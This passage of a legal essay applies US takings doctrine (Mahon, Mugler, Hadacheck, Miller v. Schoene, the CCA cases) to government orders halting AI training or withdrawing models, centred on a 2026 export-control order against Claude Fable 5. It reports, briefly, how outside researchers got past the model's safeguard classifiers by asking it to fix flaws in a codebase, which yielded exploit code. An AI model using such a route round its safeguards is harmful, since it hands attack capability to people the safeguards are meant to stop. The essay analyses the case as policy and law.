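# Must the Government Pay When It Halts a Frontier AI Training Run or Withdraws a Deployed Model? Diminution in Value and Noxious Use in US Takings Law

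## The Takings Clause and two kinds of order to an AI developer

When a government stops a company from training an artificial intelligence (AI) model or offering one to customers, either the company and its investors bear the loss or the government compensates them at taxpayers' expense. In the United States, who bears the loss depends largely on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The clause binds the federal government directly, and since 1897 the Supreme Court has held the states to the same rule through the Fourteenth Amendment.

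The Takings Clause lets the government take property but requires it to pay. The clause clearly applies when a state builds a road across a farm. It is harder to decide whether it applies when an order leaves the owner in possession but forbids the use that made the property valuable. An order to an AI developer would probably be of this second kind, because the company would keep its computers, code and model but lose the right to finish the model or sell access to it.

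### Taking property and restricting its use

Eminent domain is the government's power to acquire private property for a public purpose whether or not the owner wants to sell. A highway department that needs a strip of farmland files a condemnation suit, takes title, and pays the farmer, normally at market value. The police power is the government's power to restrict conduct and property to protect health, safety and welfare. A city uses it when it closes a restaurant with rats in the kitchen, and it does not compensate the owner for a month's lost revenue. The police power belongs to the states, while the federal government has only the powers the Constitution lists, such as regulating commerce with foreign nations. But courts ask much the same question about a federal restriction, which is whether it regulated the property or took it.

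A regulatory taking is a rule or order that leaves property with its owner but restricts it so severely that the law treats the property as taken. Governments rarely concede that they have imposed one, so they don't file a condemnation suit or offer to pay, and the owner has to sue for payment afterward. Lawyers call this suit inverse condemnation because the owner brings it instead of the government.

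An owner seeking more than $10,000 from the federal government sues in the Court of Federal Claims, generally within six years. The owner accepts the order as valid and asks for money rather than cancellation, so the claim can continue after the order ends. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a government that lifts a restriction amounting to a taking must still pay for the time the restriction was in force.

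### Training runs, deployed models and the orders that stop them

A model of the kind behind Claude or ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which determine how it behaves. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, explains that the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model. In a training run, the developer starts with random weights and feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, while software adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the data a little better. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't force the run to start over. Deployment means making the finished model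 available, usually over the internet. A user sends a prompt, and the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers and returns a reply. Because the user never receives the weights, the developer can switch the model off for everyone within hours.

A halt order is a government order to stop a training run before it is complete. The developer keeps its chips and its latest checkpoint, which may already be a capable model or may be of little use, and bears the cost of the computing done so far. A withdrawal order is a government order to stop offering a model already in use. The developer keeps the finished weights but loses the business of selling access to them. Valuing the loss is a different problem under each order, because a withdrawn model has customers and a revenue record, while an unfinished one has only forecasts.

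### The Fable 5 order

The United States has one clear example of a withdrawal order, though it is not a perfect fit for the definition.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 to the general public. The same day it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a program it runs with the US government. Fable's main safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests, such as those about cyberattacks, and route them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Without them, it wrote, Fable's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage." It also conceded that it probably could not prevent every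 jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its safeguards).

Anthropic told officials several times about the June 9 release date and they did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials with a report in which its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10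 p.m. users had lost access.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to foreign persons anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export rules treat people as foreign if they are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and entities as foreign if they are not incorporated there. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access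 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identified it as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Lawyers still disagree about whether export law covers a model's reply to a user over the internet.

The letter's terms therefore left Anthropic free to serve Americans. But the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. In a takings suit, the government could argue that Anthropic chose the total shutdown, and Anthropic could answer that it had no other way to comply. Because the order lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic probably has the stronger argument. That argument would be weaker after six months, by which time the company might have built a system to check nationality.

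The harm may also have extended beyond the two models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, noted that the order could deter investors just after the company had filed confidentially to list its shares, and that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion.

#### The dispute over the jailbreak

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard, but they disagree about what the bypass unlocked. Administration officials said it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut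 down*. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic told it that the White House had never raised the matter.

A month later Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that the letter had gone out without an interagency review and said none was necessary.

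Anthropic published its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the night of the shutdown. It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

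After two weeks with Amazon's report, Anthropic added detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The June 12 statement had not mentioned that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

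This comparison is the most specific evidence that either side has made public, and it favors Anthropic. If a weaker model already on sale can write the same exploit, taking Fable off the market deprives an attacker of very little. But the test is Anthropic's own, and the government does not appear to have published a competing analysis. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which she got from Anthropic, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents. On a more cautious reading, the government was worried less about what this jailbreak yielded than about what the next one might. Anthropic had written that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

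#### Lifting and return

The government relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed under restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. On June 30 he withdrew the June 12 controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). His announcement cited his department's evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", an export law term for the chance of a product reaching people who should not have it.

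*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to detect and address security risks proactively, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. In its own post, Anthropic also promises government evaluators earlier access to new models and significant computing power for testing and research. It is unclear whether these commitments were formal conditions or assurances that contributed to the decision.

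The company had also trained a new classifier that, by its figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, so the version of Fable 5 restored on July 1 was slightly less useful to programmers than the one taken offline on June 12. Anthropic restored the model to users worldwide on its own platforms first, with the large cloud services to follow. By then, a set of US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the rest of its Glasswing partners.

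### Lawsuits so far, and the missing halt order

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for attorneys. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and its software team includes Canadians working from Canada. It asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement while the case went on, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under two statutes on exports and economic emergencies and had violated the statute on agency procedure. The suit sought to cancel the order rather than to make the government pay for it. Legion dropped the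 case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The dismissal left the legality of the order undecided.

Anthropic was not a party. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to label it a "supply chain risk," but it does not appear to have sued over the Fable 5 order. No one appears to have filed a takings claim over the order either. If the six-year filing period runs from June 12, 2026, a claimant has until June 2032 to file.

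No US authority is publicly known to have issued a halt order. The June letter intruded on Anthropic's internal work by cutting off foreign employees who needed the two models to do their jobs. But it concerned finished models, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it forbade Anthropic to train the next one.

Developers sometimes delay a run themselves. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Pretraining is the long first stage of a training run. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. The delay has some of the same effects as a halt order, chiefly a later product and later revenue. Anthropic has no takings claim, because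 the government took nothing.

That distinction is harder to draw when officials pressure a company before issuing an order. If Anthropic had given in to the 90-minute demand on June 12, both models would still have gone offline, and the government could later have argued that the company had acted voluntarily. More demands of this kind seem likely. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

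A court deciding whether such an order requires payment would use two ideas from *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon*, a 1922 Supreme Court case about coal mining beneath a house. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, held that a regulation becomes a taking when it destroys too much of the property's value. Justice Louis Brandeis, the lone dissenter, argued that stopping a use that endangers the public is not a taking, however much the owner loses.

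## How much loss of value is too much: Holmes's test

### The coal under the Mahons' house

In 1878 the Pennsylvania Coal Company sold the surface of a lot in Pennsylvania's anthracite country and kept the coal underneath. The buyer, Margaret Mahon's father, accepted in the deed the risk of a cave-in and gave up any claim for damage from mining. Pennsylvania law treated the right to have the surface supported as a separate piece of real property, and the company kept that too. It could therefore dig out the coal that supported a house and owe nothing if the house sank.

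Some cities had bought only the surface of their streets. Scranton joined the case and sent the justices photographs of collapsed streets and houses, a damaged school, and a coffin exposed in a caved-in grave, as Treanor (1998) recounts in *Jam for Justice Holmes*. In May 1921 the state legislature had responded to the cave-ins with the Kohler Act, which outlawed mining anthracite in a way that made houses, workplaces, public buildings, streets or cemeteries sink. The Act exempted thinly populated townships. It also exempted land whose surface belonged to the coal owner, if that land lay more than 150 feet from anyone else's improved property.

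Later in 1921 the company told Mahon and her husband that it was about to mine under their house, and they sued under the Act to stop it. The trial court found that the mining would cause the damage they feared, but refused an injunction because it considered the Act unconstitutional. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed, calling the Act a legitimate use of the police power. On December 11, 1922, in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon*, the US Supreme Court struck down the Act.

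The state paid the company nothing. The company was defending its right to mine, so the Court had to decide only whether Pennsylvania could enforce the ban without paying. Because the Court did not have to value the coal, the case that lawyers cite for the diminution-in-value test contains no percentage of lost value.

### Holmes's argument

Holmes began by conceding that "Government hardly could go on" if it had to pay each time a new law lowered the value of somebody's property, as nearly every new law does. Owners hold some of their property's value subject to an implied limit, and they bear the loss when the police power requires it.

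But the implied limit must have limits, or the Constitution would not protect property at all. Holmes wrote that one "fact for consideration" in finding those limits is the extent of the diminution. When the loss "reaches a certain magnitude," the government must, in most cases if not all, use eminent domain and pay. He did not specify the magnitude, but he said that courts should give the greatest weight to the legislature's judgment.

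The company still owned all its coal, so Holmes had to explain why a ban on mining could be a taking. He reasoned that coal has value because someone can mine it at a profit, so making it "commercially impracticable" to mine has nearly the same effect as appropriating or destroying it. An AI developer could make the same argument about model weights that it may store but not use. The argument would be weaker if the order still allowed a profitable use, as the Fable 5 order formally did by letting Anthropic serve Americans.

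Holmes also assumed that Pennsylvania had a problem serious enough to justify eminent domain. The question "at bottom," he wrote, was who should bear the loss. The homeowners and cities had chosen to buy the surface without the right to have it supported, and they were not entitled to more than they had bought just because their risk had become a danger.

#### Average reciprocity of advantage

An earlier Pennsylvania statute had also forced companies to leave coal in the ground, and the Court had upheld it in *Plymouth Coal v. Pennsylvania* (1914). Under that law, neighboring mines each left a pillar of coal along their shared boundary. If one mine closed and filled with water, the barrier protected the miners next door.

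Holmes distinguished that law partly because it protected employees and partly because it secured "an average reciprocity of advantage." He meant that a rule can burden each owner and also benefit each owner by binding the neighbors. The benefit then serves as rough payment in kind, though it need not match each owner's loss exactly. The Kohler Act gave coal companies no such benefit. (Brandeis replied in dissent that a law against a public danger doesn't need to provide one.)

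It is hard to find reciprocity in the Fable 5 order, which bound one company while its competitors kept selling. The case for reciprocity would be stronger if a halt order covered every frontier developer. Each company would lose time, but so would its rivals, and each would be safer from accidents with the others' models. A court might still doubt that these benefits were fair compensation, because the leading developer would probably lose more from a general halt than a developer that was behind.

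#### Emergencies

American law had long allowed officials to blow up a house, without paying the owner, to stop a fire from spreading. Holmes doubted how far such exceptions went and suspected that they rested "as much upon tradition as upon principle." He also thought that the rent controls Washington and New York had adopted because of wartime crowding went "to the verge of the law," even though they were temporary and an impartial board decided what landlords should receive. Later courts have deferred more to governments in emergencies than Holmes did. But a government that relied on *Mahon* itself would gain little by claiming an emergency, especially if its order had no end date and offered no payment.

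### Loss weighed against the public interest

In deciding the Mahons' own claim, Holmes weighed the company's loss against the public's gain from the Act, which he thought was small. He reasoned that the case concerned a single private house, that damage to it was not a public nuisance, and that the company could keep the residents safe by warning them, as it had done. The Act's exemptions also let companies undermine land they owned, which Holmes took as evidence that the public interest in stopping subsidence was limited. He concluded that this interest did not justify abolishing "a very valuable estate" in land.

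Anthropic could make a similar argument from its finding that models still on the market could write the same exploit as Fable 5. The government could answer that the Mahons' family had accepted the risk in a deed, but the victims of a cyberattack would not have agreed to any risk.

Treanor finds more evidence in Holmes's other opinions that Holmes never meant to decide cases solely by the percentage of value lost. In *Erie Railroad v. Board of Public Utility Commissioners* (1921), Holmes wrote that a state's regulations could drive a railroad into bankruptcy without entitling it to compensation.

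The second half of the *Mahon* opinion fits this reading less well. Holmes's first draft stopped after the Mahons' claim, but Chief Justice William Howard Taft persuaded him to rule on the whole Act, including mining under streets. Such mining was an obvious danger to the public, as Scranton's photographs showed, but Holmes struck the Act down anyway. He explained why in a February 1923 letter to Felix Frankfurter, then a Harvard law professor, saying he regretted not having separated more clearly the public's general rights from its rights in a particular place, where it could be only because it had paid. In his view, the city had bought a street without the right to support and now wanted that right for free.

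If that was Holmes's reason, this half of the opinion gives an AI developer limited support, because a government that halts a training run to prevent harm is not improving a street or any other property of its own.

### What percentages courts have accepted

Later courts measured "the extent of the diminution" as the value lost divided by the value before the regulation. Owners have lost some cases in which this fraction was very large.

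The usual starting point is *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Company* (1926), in which the Supreme Court upheld zoning. Ambler owned vacant land near Cleveland that it was holding for industry. Its complaint alleged that the land was worth about $10,000 an acre for industrial use and no more than $2,500 if limited to housing, a loss of 75 percent. That figure was only an allegation, and the loss on the whole tract was smaller because the ordinance left most of it open to industry. Lawyers therefore overstate *Euclid* when they cite it, as they often do, as a case in which an owner lost three-quarters of its property's value and got nothing. The Court had already rejected a claim over a larger alleged loss, of more than 90 percent, in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), after Los Angeles closed a brickyard as a nuisance.

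*Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993) concerned pension liability, not land. A company stopped contributing to a pension plan it shared with other employers, and a federal statute made it pay its share of the plan's shortfall. The bill came to 46 percent of the shareholders' equity. The Court found no taking and, citing *Euclid* and *Hadacheck*, said that even a serious fall in value does not by itself prove one.

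Owners with percentage losses similar to Ambler's have sometimes won. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, ruled for turkey breeders in an area under quarantine for avian flu. Their flock was healthy, but they could no longer sell its eggs for hatching, and they sold the birds for slaughter at a loss of 77 percent. In *Florida Rock v. United States* (1999), the Court of Federal Claims found a taking where federal officials had refused a permit to mine limestone under a wetland, which reduced the land's value by about 73 percent.

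A group of housing cases showed that the method of calculating a loss can matter as much as the facts. Developers had taken federally insured mortgages and agreed to rent to low-income tenants at controlled rents. Their contracts let them pay off the mortgages after 20 years and leave the program. Congress restricted that right in 1987 and 1990, and owners sued for the years they had to stay. In *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit compared the return the owners could earn on their equity, about 0.3 percent a year, with the 8.5 percent available from a safe bond. By that measure the owners had lost 96 percent of their return, and the court found a taking.

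Four years later, in another appeal under the same name, the Federal Circuit began requiring courts to compare the income lost during the restriction with the value of the whole property, including the years after the restriction ended. This change decided the case of CCA Associates, which owned one apartment complex. CCA had won in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *CCA Associates v. U.S.* (2007), with a loss of about 81 percent under the return-on-equity method. Under the new method, the loss was 18 percent. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) held that this was too small to be a taking, and the court added that it knew of no taking based on a loss below 50 percent.

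A developer suing the federal government would probably face this precedent. A loss of less than half the model's value would be a very weak basis for a claim. A larger loss would give the developer an argument, but even a 90 percent loss would not guarantee success. A claim over a short order would be weakest under the method used in *CCA*, because the court would compare a few weeks of lost revenue with the model's value over its whole commercial life.

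These figures apply only when the government restricts use. When it physically invades property, a smaller loss can be enough. In *United States v. Cress* (1917), federal dams on a Kentucky river periodically flooded the plaintiff's land and destroyed about half its value. The Supreme Court called that a taking, as Friedman (1986) notes in *A Search For Seizure*.

### Why no fixed threshold emerged

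Holmes wrote that whether a law goes too far is "a question of degree" that general propositions cannot settle, and he did not want a test for it. He told his friend Harold Laski that people naturally differ over such questions.

Treanor gives a further reason. Before *Mahon*, the Court had used loss of value mainly to review the rates that states set for railroads and other regulated businesses, and for rates the test could produce fairly definite answers. Holmes extended it to property in general, where it is much harder to say how large a loss is too large.

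The public interest also varies from case to case, so a loss that is acceptable for one purpose can be excessive for another. During the Second World War the government ordered gold mines to stop mining, to free their workers for more urgent mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court found no taking. As Friedman reports, Justice Harold Burton accepted that regulation can reduce value so far that it becomes a taking, but wrote that whether it does depends on the circumstances of each case. The modern *Penn Central* test keeps that approach by making economic impact one factor among several. In *Yancey* the Federal Circuit said that no automatic numerical barrier stops an owner with a smaller loss from winning.

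The Supreme Court has also had so few successful claims that it has little basis for setting a threshold. According to Brauneis's *The foundation of our 'regulatory takings' jurisprudence*, the Court found a regulatory taking without any physical appropriation or destruction at most four times before 1986.

### Was *Mahon* a takings case?

*Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, a Congressional Research Service report, calls *Mahon* the most historically important takings decision, but historians disagree about whether it was a takings decision.

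Brauneis argued in 1996 that Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon was not decided under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. The Kohler Act was a state law, and in 1922 the Court reviewed state laws under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, without applying the Fifth Amendment to the states directly. Holmes warned that without some limit "the contract and due process clauses are gone," and the official summary of the opinion rests the result on the same two clauses. In Brauneis's reading, Holmes thought the Constitution protected the advantages an owner already had under existing law. A state could change those advantages gradually, but it had to compensate owners for a radical change, and loss of value helped to show how radical the change was.

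Treanor, writing two years later, agrees that *Mahon* was technically a due process case. But he rejects any likeness to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours over Holmes's dissent. He argues that Holmes balanced public against private interests and heavily favored the government. In Treanor's account, Holmes ruled for owners only when the public benefit was trivial or when the government wanted something for its own property without paying.

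Brauneis has the stronger argument about the constitutional text, and Treanor largely concedes the point. Treanor's claim about the tilt is harder to prove because, as he acknowledges, Holmes never set out his theory in full, but it does explain how Holmes could dissent in *Lochner* and later write *Mahon*.

The choice of clause once affected the remedy. In 1976 and 1979, the highest courts of New York and California read *Mahon* as a due process case and concluded that an owner could have an excessive regulation struck down but could not collect money for it. The Supreme Court rejected that position in *First English* in 1987. It now treats *Mahon* as the foundation of regulatory takings law, regardless of which clause Holmes had in mind.

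Treanor's reading could still help either side in an AI case. If Holmes always balanced, the government would not have to pay merely because a model lost all its value. It also could not avoid paying merely by calling the model dangerous, because a court would still have to weigh the danger against the loss.

### Objections to the test

The most common complaint is that "too far" doesn't specify where the line is. Brauneis collects several versions of this complaint. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that *Mahon* "offered little insight into when" a regulation goes too far, and the property scholar Carol Rose blamed the opinion for most of the current confusion about takings. William Wade, an economist who writes on measuring these losses, sees little or no progress toward consistency in the 35 years after *Penn Central*.

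This vagueness can prolong litigation. CCA Associates sued in 1997 and did not get a final ruling from the Federal Circuit until 2011. An official deciding whether to withdraw an AI model can't wait 14 years to learn whether taxpayers will owe the developer billions of dollars. A fixed percentage would be easier to predict, but it would ignore the seriousness of the danger and turn many cases into disputes between appraisers over a few percentage points.

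The other objection is that the fraction of value lost depends on how the court defines the asset. In *Mahon*, Holmes looked at the support right and the coal that had to stay in the ground, so the loss was close to total. Brandeis wanted to compare that coal with the company's whole property, including everything it could still mine, in which case he thought the loss might be negligible.

A developer would face the same difficulty. A permanent worldwide withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 might remove nearly all of the model's value, but it would remove a much smaller share of the value of Anthropic as a whole. Landowners have sometimes persuaded courts to look only at the part of the property that a regulation affects. But Treanor notes that in *Concrete Pipe* the Supreme Court declined to extend that approach beyond real property, so a software company may find it harder to use than a coal company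 would.

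## The noxious-use exception: Brandeis's argument

Brandeis thought that Pennsylvania had stopped a dangerous activity and so had taken nothing the coal company had a right to keep, however much the company had lost. Lawyers call this idea the noxious-use exception or the nuisance exception. A public nuisance is an activity that harms or endangers the community at large, such as fouling a town's water supply, while a private nuisance harms particular neighbors.

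### The steps of the dissent

Brandeis didn't number his steps, but his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1922 decision contains this argument:

1. An owner's right to use land is not absolute, and no owner may use it in a way that creates a public nuisance.
2. A harmless use can become dangerous as conditions around it change.
3. When that happens, the legislature may forbid the use without paying, as long as it aims to protect the public and the ban is an appropriate way to do so.
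4. The owner keeps the property, and the state neither acquires it nor makes any use of it.
5. The ban must end when the danger ends, and the owner may then go back to the old use.
6. The state has therefore taken nothing, even if it has forbidden the only profitable use.

Brandeis supported the last step with two cases from the 1880s, one about a brewery and one about margarine. According to Justia's summary of the margarine case, *Powell v. Pennsylvania* (1888), the Court let the legislature decide whether to regulate a business or suppress it entirely.

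If mining anthracite necessarily released poisonous gas, Brandeis supposed, no one would doubt the state's power to stop the mining without buying the coal fields. He then asked why the state should have to pay when it forbids digging that exposes the community to similar dangers by making the ground collapse.

The gas example is persuasive partly because the gas would reach people who had never agreed to the risk, whereas the Mahons' family had accepted the risk of a cave-in. Brandeis replied that private parties cannot contract away the state's power to protect public safety. The Court had already made railroads build road crossings at their own expense despite contracts to the contrary. The gas example also assumes that the harm is certain. Many AI cases would be harder because they would involve a disaster that might never happen.

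Brandeis thought reciprocity of advantage mattered only when a law confers benefits on property owners, as with a drainage project or a rule about the shared wall between two houses. Such a law is meant to improve the owners' property, so it is fair to ask whether each owner who bears the cost also gains. He saw no reason to ask this about a law against a public danger. The Court had let governments stop owners from using oil tanks, a brickyard, a livery stable, a billiard hall, a margarine factory and a brewery. Brandeis wrote that these owners had received nothing in return except "the advantage of living and doing business in a civilized community," and that the coal companies received that too. On this view, it would not matter by itself that the Fable 5 order restricted one company and left its competitors alone.

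### The brewery and the brickyard

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal. Three years later Kansas voters amended the state constitution to ban making or selling alcohol, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. Mugler kept brewing, and the state prosecuted him. According to the text of *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) on FindLaw, the two sides agreed that the building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 for anything else.

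The Supreme Court upheld Mugler's convictions. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a ban on using property in ways that valid legislation declares harmful to health, morals or safety "cannot, in any just sense, be deemed a taking." He contrasted stopping a nuisance with taking "unoffending property" from "an innocent owner." Mugler had built the brewery lawfully, but this didn't help him because Kansas had never promised to leave its liquor laws unchanged.

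The same decision covered a second brewery, which Kansas wanted to shut down as a nuisance. Justice Stephen Field accepted Mugler's convictions but dissented on the second brewery. He objected that the statute required officers to destroy the equipment along with the liquor, even if the equipment could be used in another business. His objection marks a limit on what *Mugler* can support, because Harlan's main argument was about forbidding a use, and destroying equipment goes further.

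*Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) tested the claim that a harmless use can become a dangerous one. In 1902 Hadacheck bought eight acres outside Los Angeles, far from any houses, for the clay underneath, and made bricks there. The city grew, annexed the area and banned brickmaking in a district of about three square miles. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Hadacheck's petition alleged that his land was worth about $800,000 for brickmaking and no more than $60,000 for anything else, which would be a loss of 92.5 percent. The city did not specifically dispute the figures, but it produced sworn statements that the fumes, soot and dust had made people nearby sick.

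It is easy to sympathize with Hadacheck, whose brickyard was there before the houses. The U.S. Supreme Court answered, according to the official summary of *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), that "there must be progress" and that private interests must yield to it. If the first user of land could insist on payment before any later restriction, one brickyard could hold up the growth of a city. That is a good reason to let the city close the yard, but a weaker reason to make Hadacheck bear the whole cost, since the city could have closed the yard and paid him.

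The Court declined to say whether a ban on digging the clay would have changed the outcome. Hadacheck could still dig it up and make bricks elsewhere, although he said transport would be prohibitively expensive. California's highest court had earlier struck down a San Francisco ordinance that banned quarrying outright, because it deprived owners of the stone itself.

Hadacheck also complained that other brickyards in the city stayed open. The Court replied that being the first business to face a ban did not make the ban unlawful, and that the city might later ban the others too.

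### The cedars and the gravel pit

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is harder to fit into Brandeis's argument. Cedar rust is a fungus that alternates between red cedars, which it hardly affects, and apple trees, which it can ruin. It can't spread from one apple tree to another, so an orchard is safe if no cedars are nearby. A 1914 Virginia law declared cedars near orchards a public nuisance and allowed a state official to order those within two miles cut down.

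The Miller family had about 200 cedars along the drive to their house. When the state ordered the trees cut down, the family received $100 for the cost of removal and could keep the wood. Fischel (2004) reports in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* that they received nothing for the loss in property value, which they estimated at $5,000 to $7,000.

Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote for a unanimous Court that Virginia had to choose between cedars and apples. Doing nothing and letting the orchards suffer would have been "none the less a choice," and the state could sacrifice the property that was worth less to the public. In the opinion as FindLaw reproduces it, Stone saw no need to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance. He therefore reached the same result as Brandeis without relying on the rule Brandeis had begun from, that no one may create a nuisance.

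This makes *Miller* look like a case in which one industry used the state against its neighbors. The growers' society had drafted the bill, and the delegate who introduced it was an apple grower. The cedar owners could expect no benefit in return, because the fungus did not threaten their trees.

Fischel, an economist, nevertheless thinks the Court got it right. Apples were worth far more than cedars, most of which had grown wild along fences and in abandoned fields, and he finds that people at the time widely accepted that the more valuable crop should take priority. The bill passed Virginia's House of Delegates 88 to 0, and Casper Miller, later the lead plaintiff, voted for it. The 1914 law provided for compensation from a tax on apple trees. Apple growers came to resist compensation claims because, in Fischel's account, owners of nearly worthless cedars were using them to drain the fund.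 West Virginia courts allowed compensation under a similar law, and the awards were so small that calculating them would have cost more than paying them.

Fischel's evidence supports saving the apples more strongly than it supports refusing to pay the cedar owners. A rule against compensation makes sense for scrub cedars in a fence row, where an appraisal would cost more than the trees are worth. But the Millers had an ornamental drive, and if their own estimate was roughly right, their loss was large enough to justify an appraisal.

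In *Goldblatt v. Hempstead* (1962), the Court ruled against the owner of a sand and gravel pit in a residential area that a New York town had in effect closed. Bayne (1993), in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, cites the case for the rule that a forbidden use need not be a nuisance under the common law, the law that judges develop case by case. Brandeis would have treated the owner's loss as irrelevant, but the Court said that comparing the property's value before and after the regulation was relevant, though "by no means conclusive." *Goldblatt* is also weak support for refusing to pay for a total loss, because nothing showed that the lot had lost value.

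### Preventing a harm or providing a benefit

Brandeis's argument requires courts to distinguish between laws that stop an owner from doing harm and laws that make an owner provide a benefit. The same law can often fit both descriptions. The Kohler Act stopped coal companies from wrecking houses, and it also gave homeowners a right of support that they had not bought.

Bayne describes the more recent case of David Lucas, who paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, intending to build houses. Two years later the state banned building there. South Carolina's highest court relied on *Mugler* and refused compensation because it saw the law as preventing serious harm to the coastline. But the legislature's reasons for protecting the beach included tourism, wildlife habitat and leisure, which sound more like public benefits than protection from harm by Lucas.

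Brandeis gave a partial answer when he wrote that a law can have a public purpose even if some private people gain from it. A limit on building heights, for example, gives the owners of low buildings free light and air. But this argument doesn't help a court decide whether a particular law prevents a harm.

One possible test is whether the neighbors are worse off than if the owner had left the property alone. This works for the brickyard, whose smoke made people ill, but not for a beach house, because almost any building leaves somebody worse off, if only by blocking a view. The test also gives the wrong answer in *Miller*, if the Court was right, because many of Virginia's cedar owners had only let wild trees grow.

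Courts therefore also have to decide what the neighbors were entitled to. Holmes started from the deed, under which the people on the surface had no right to support, while Brandeis started from their safety. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, but Brandeis's is more convincing when the harm is physical and falls on strangers, as with the poisonous gas.

#### Whether the state gains anything

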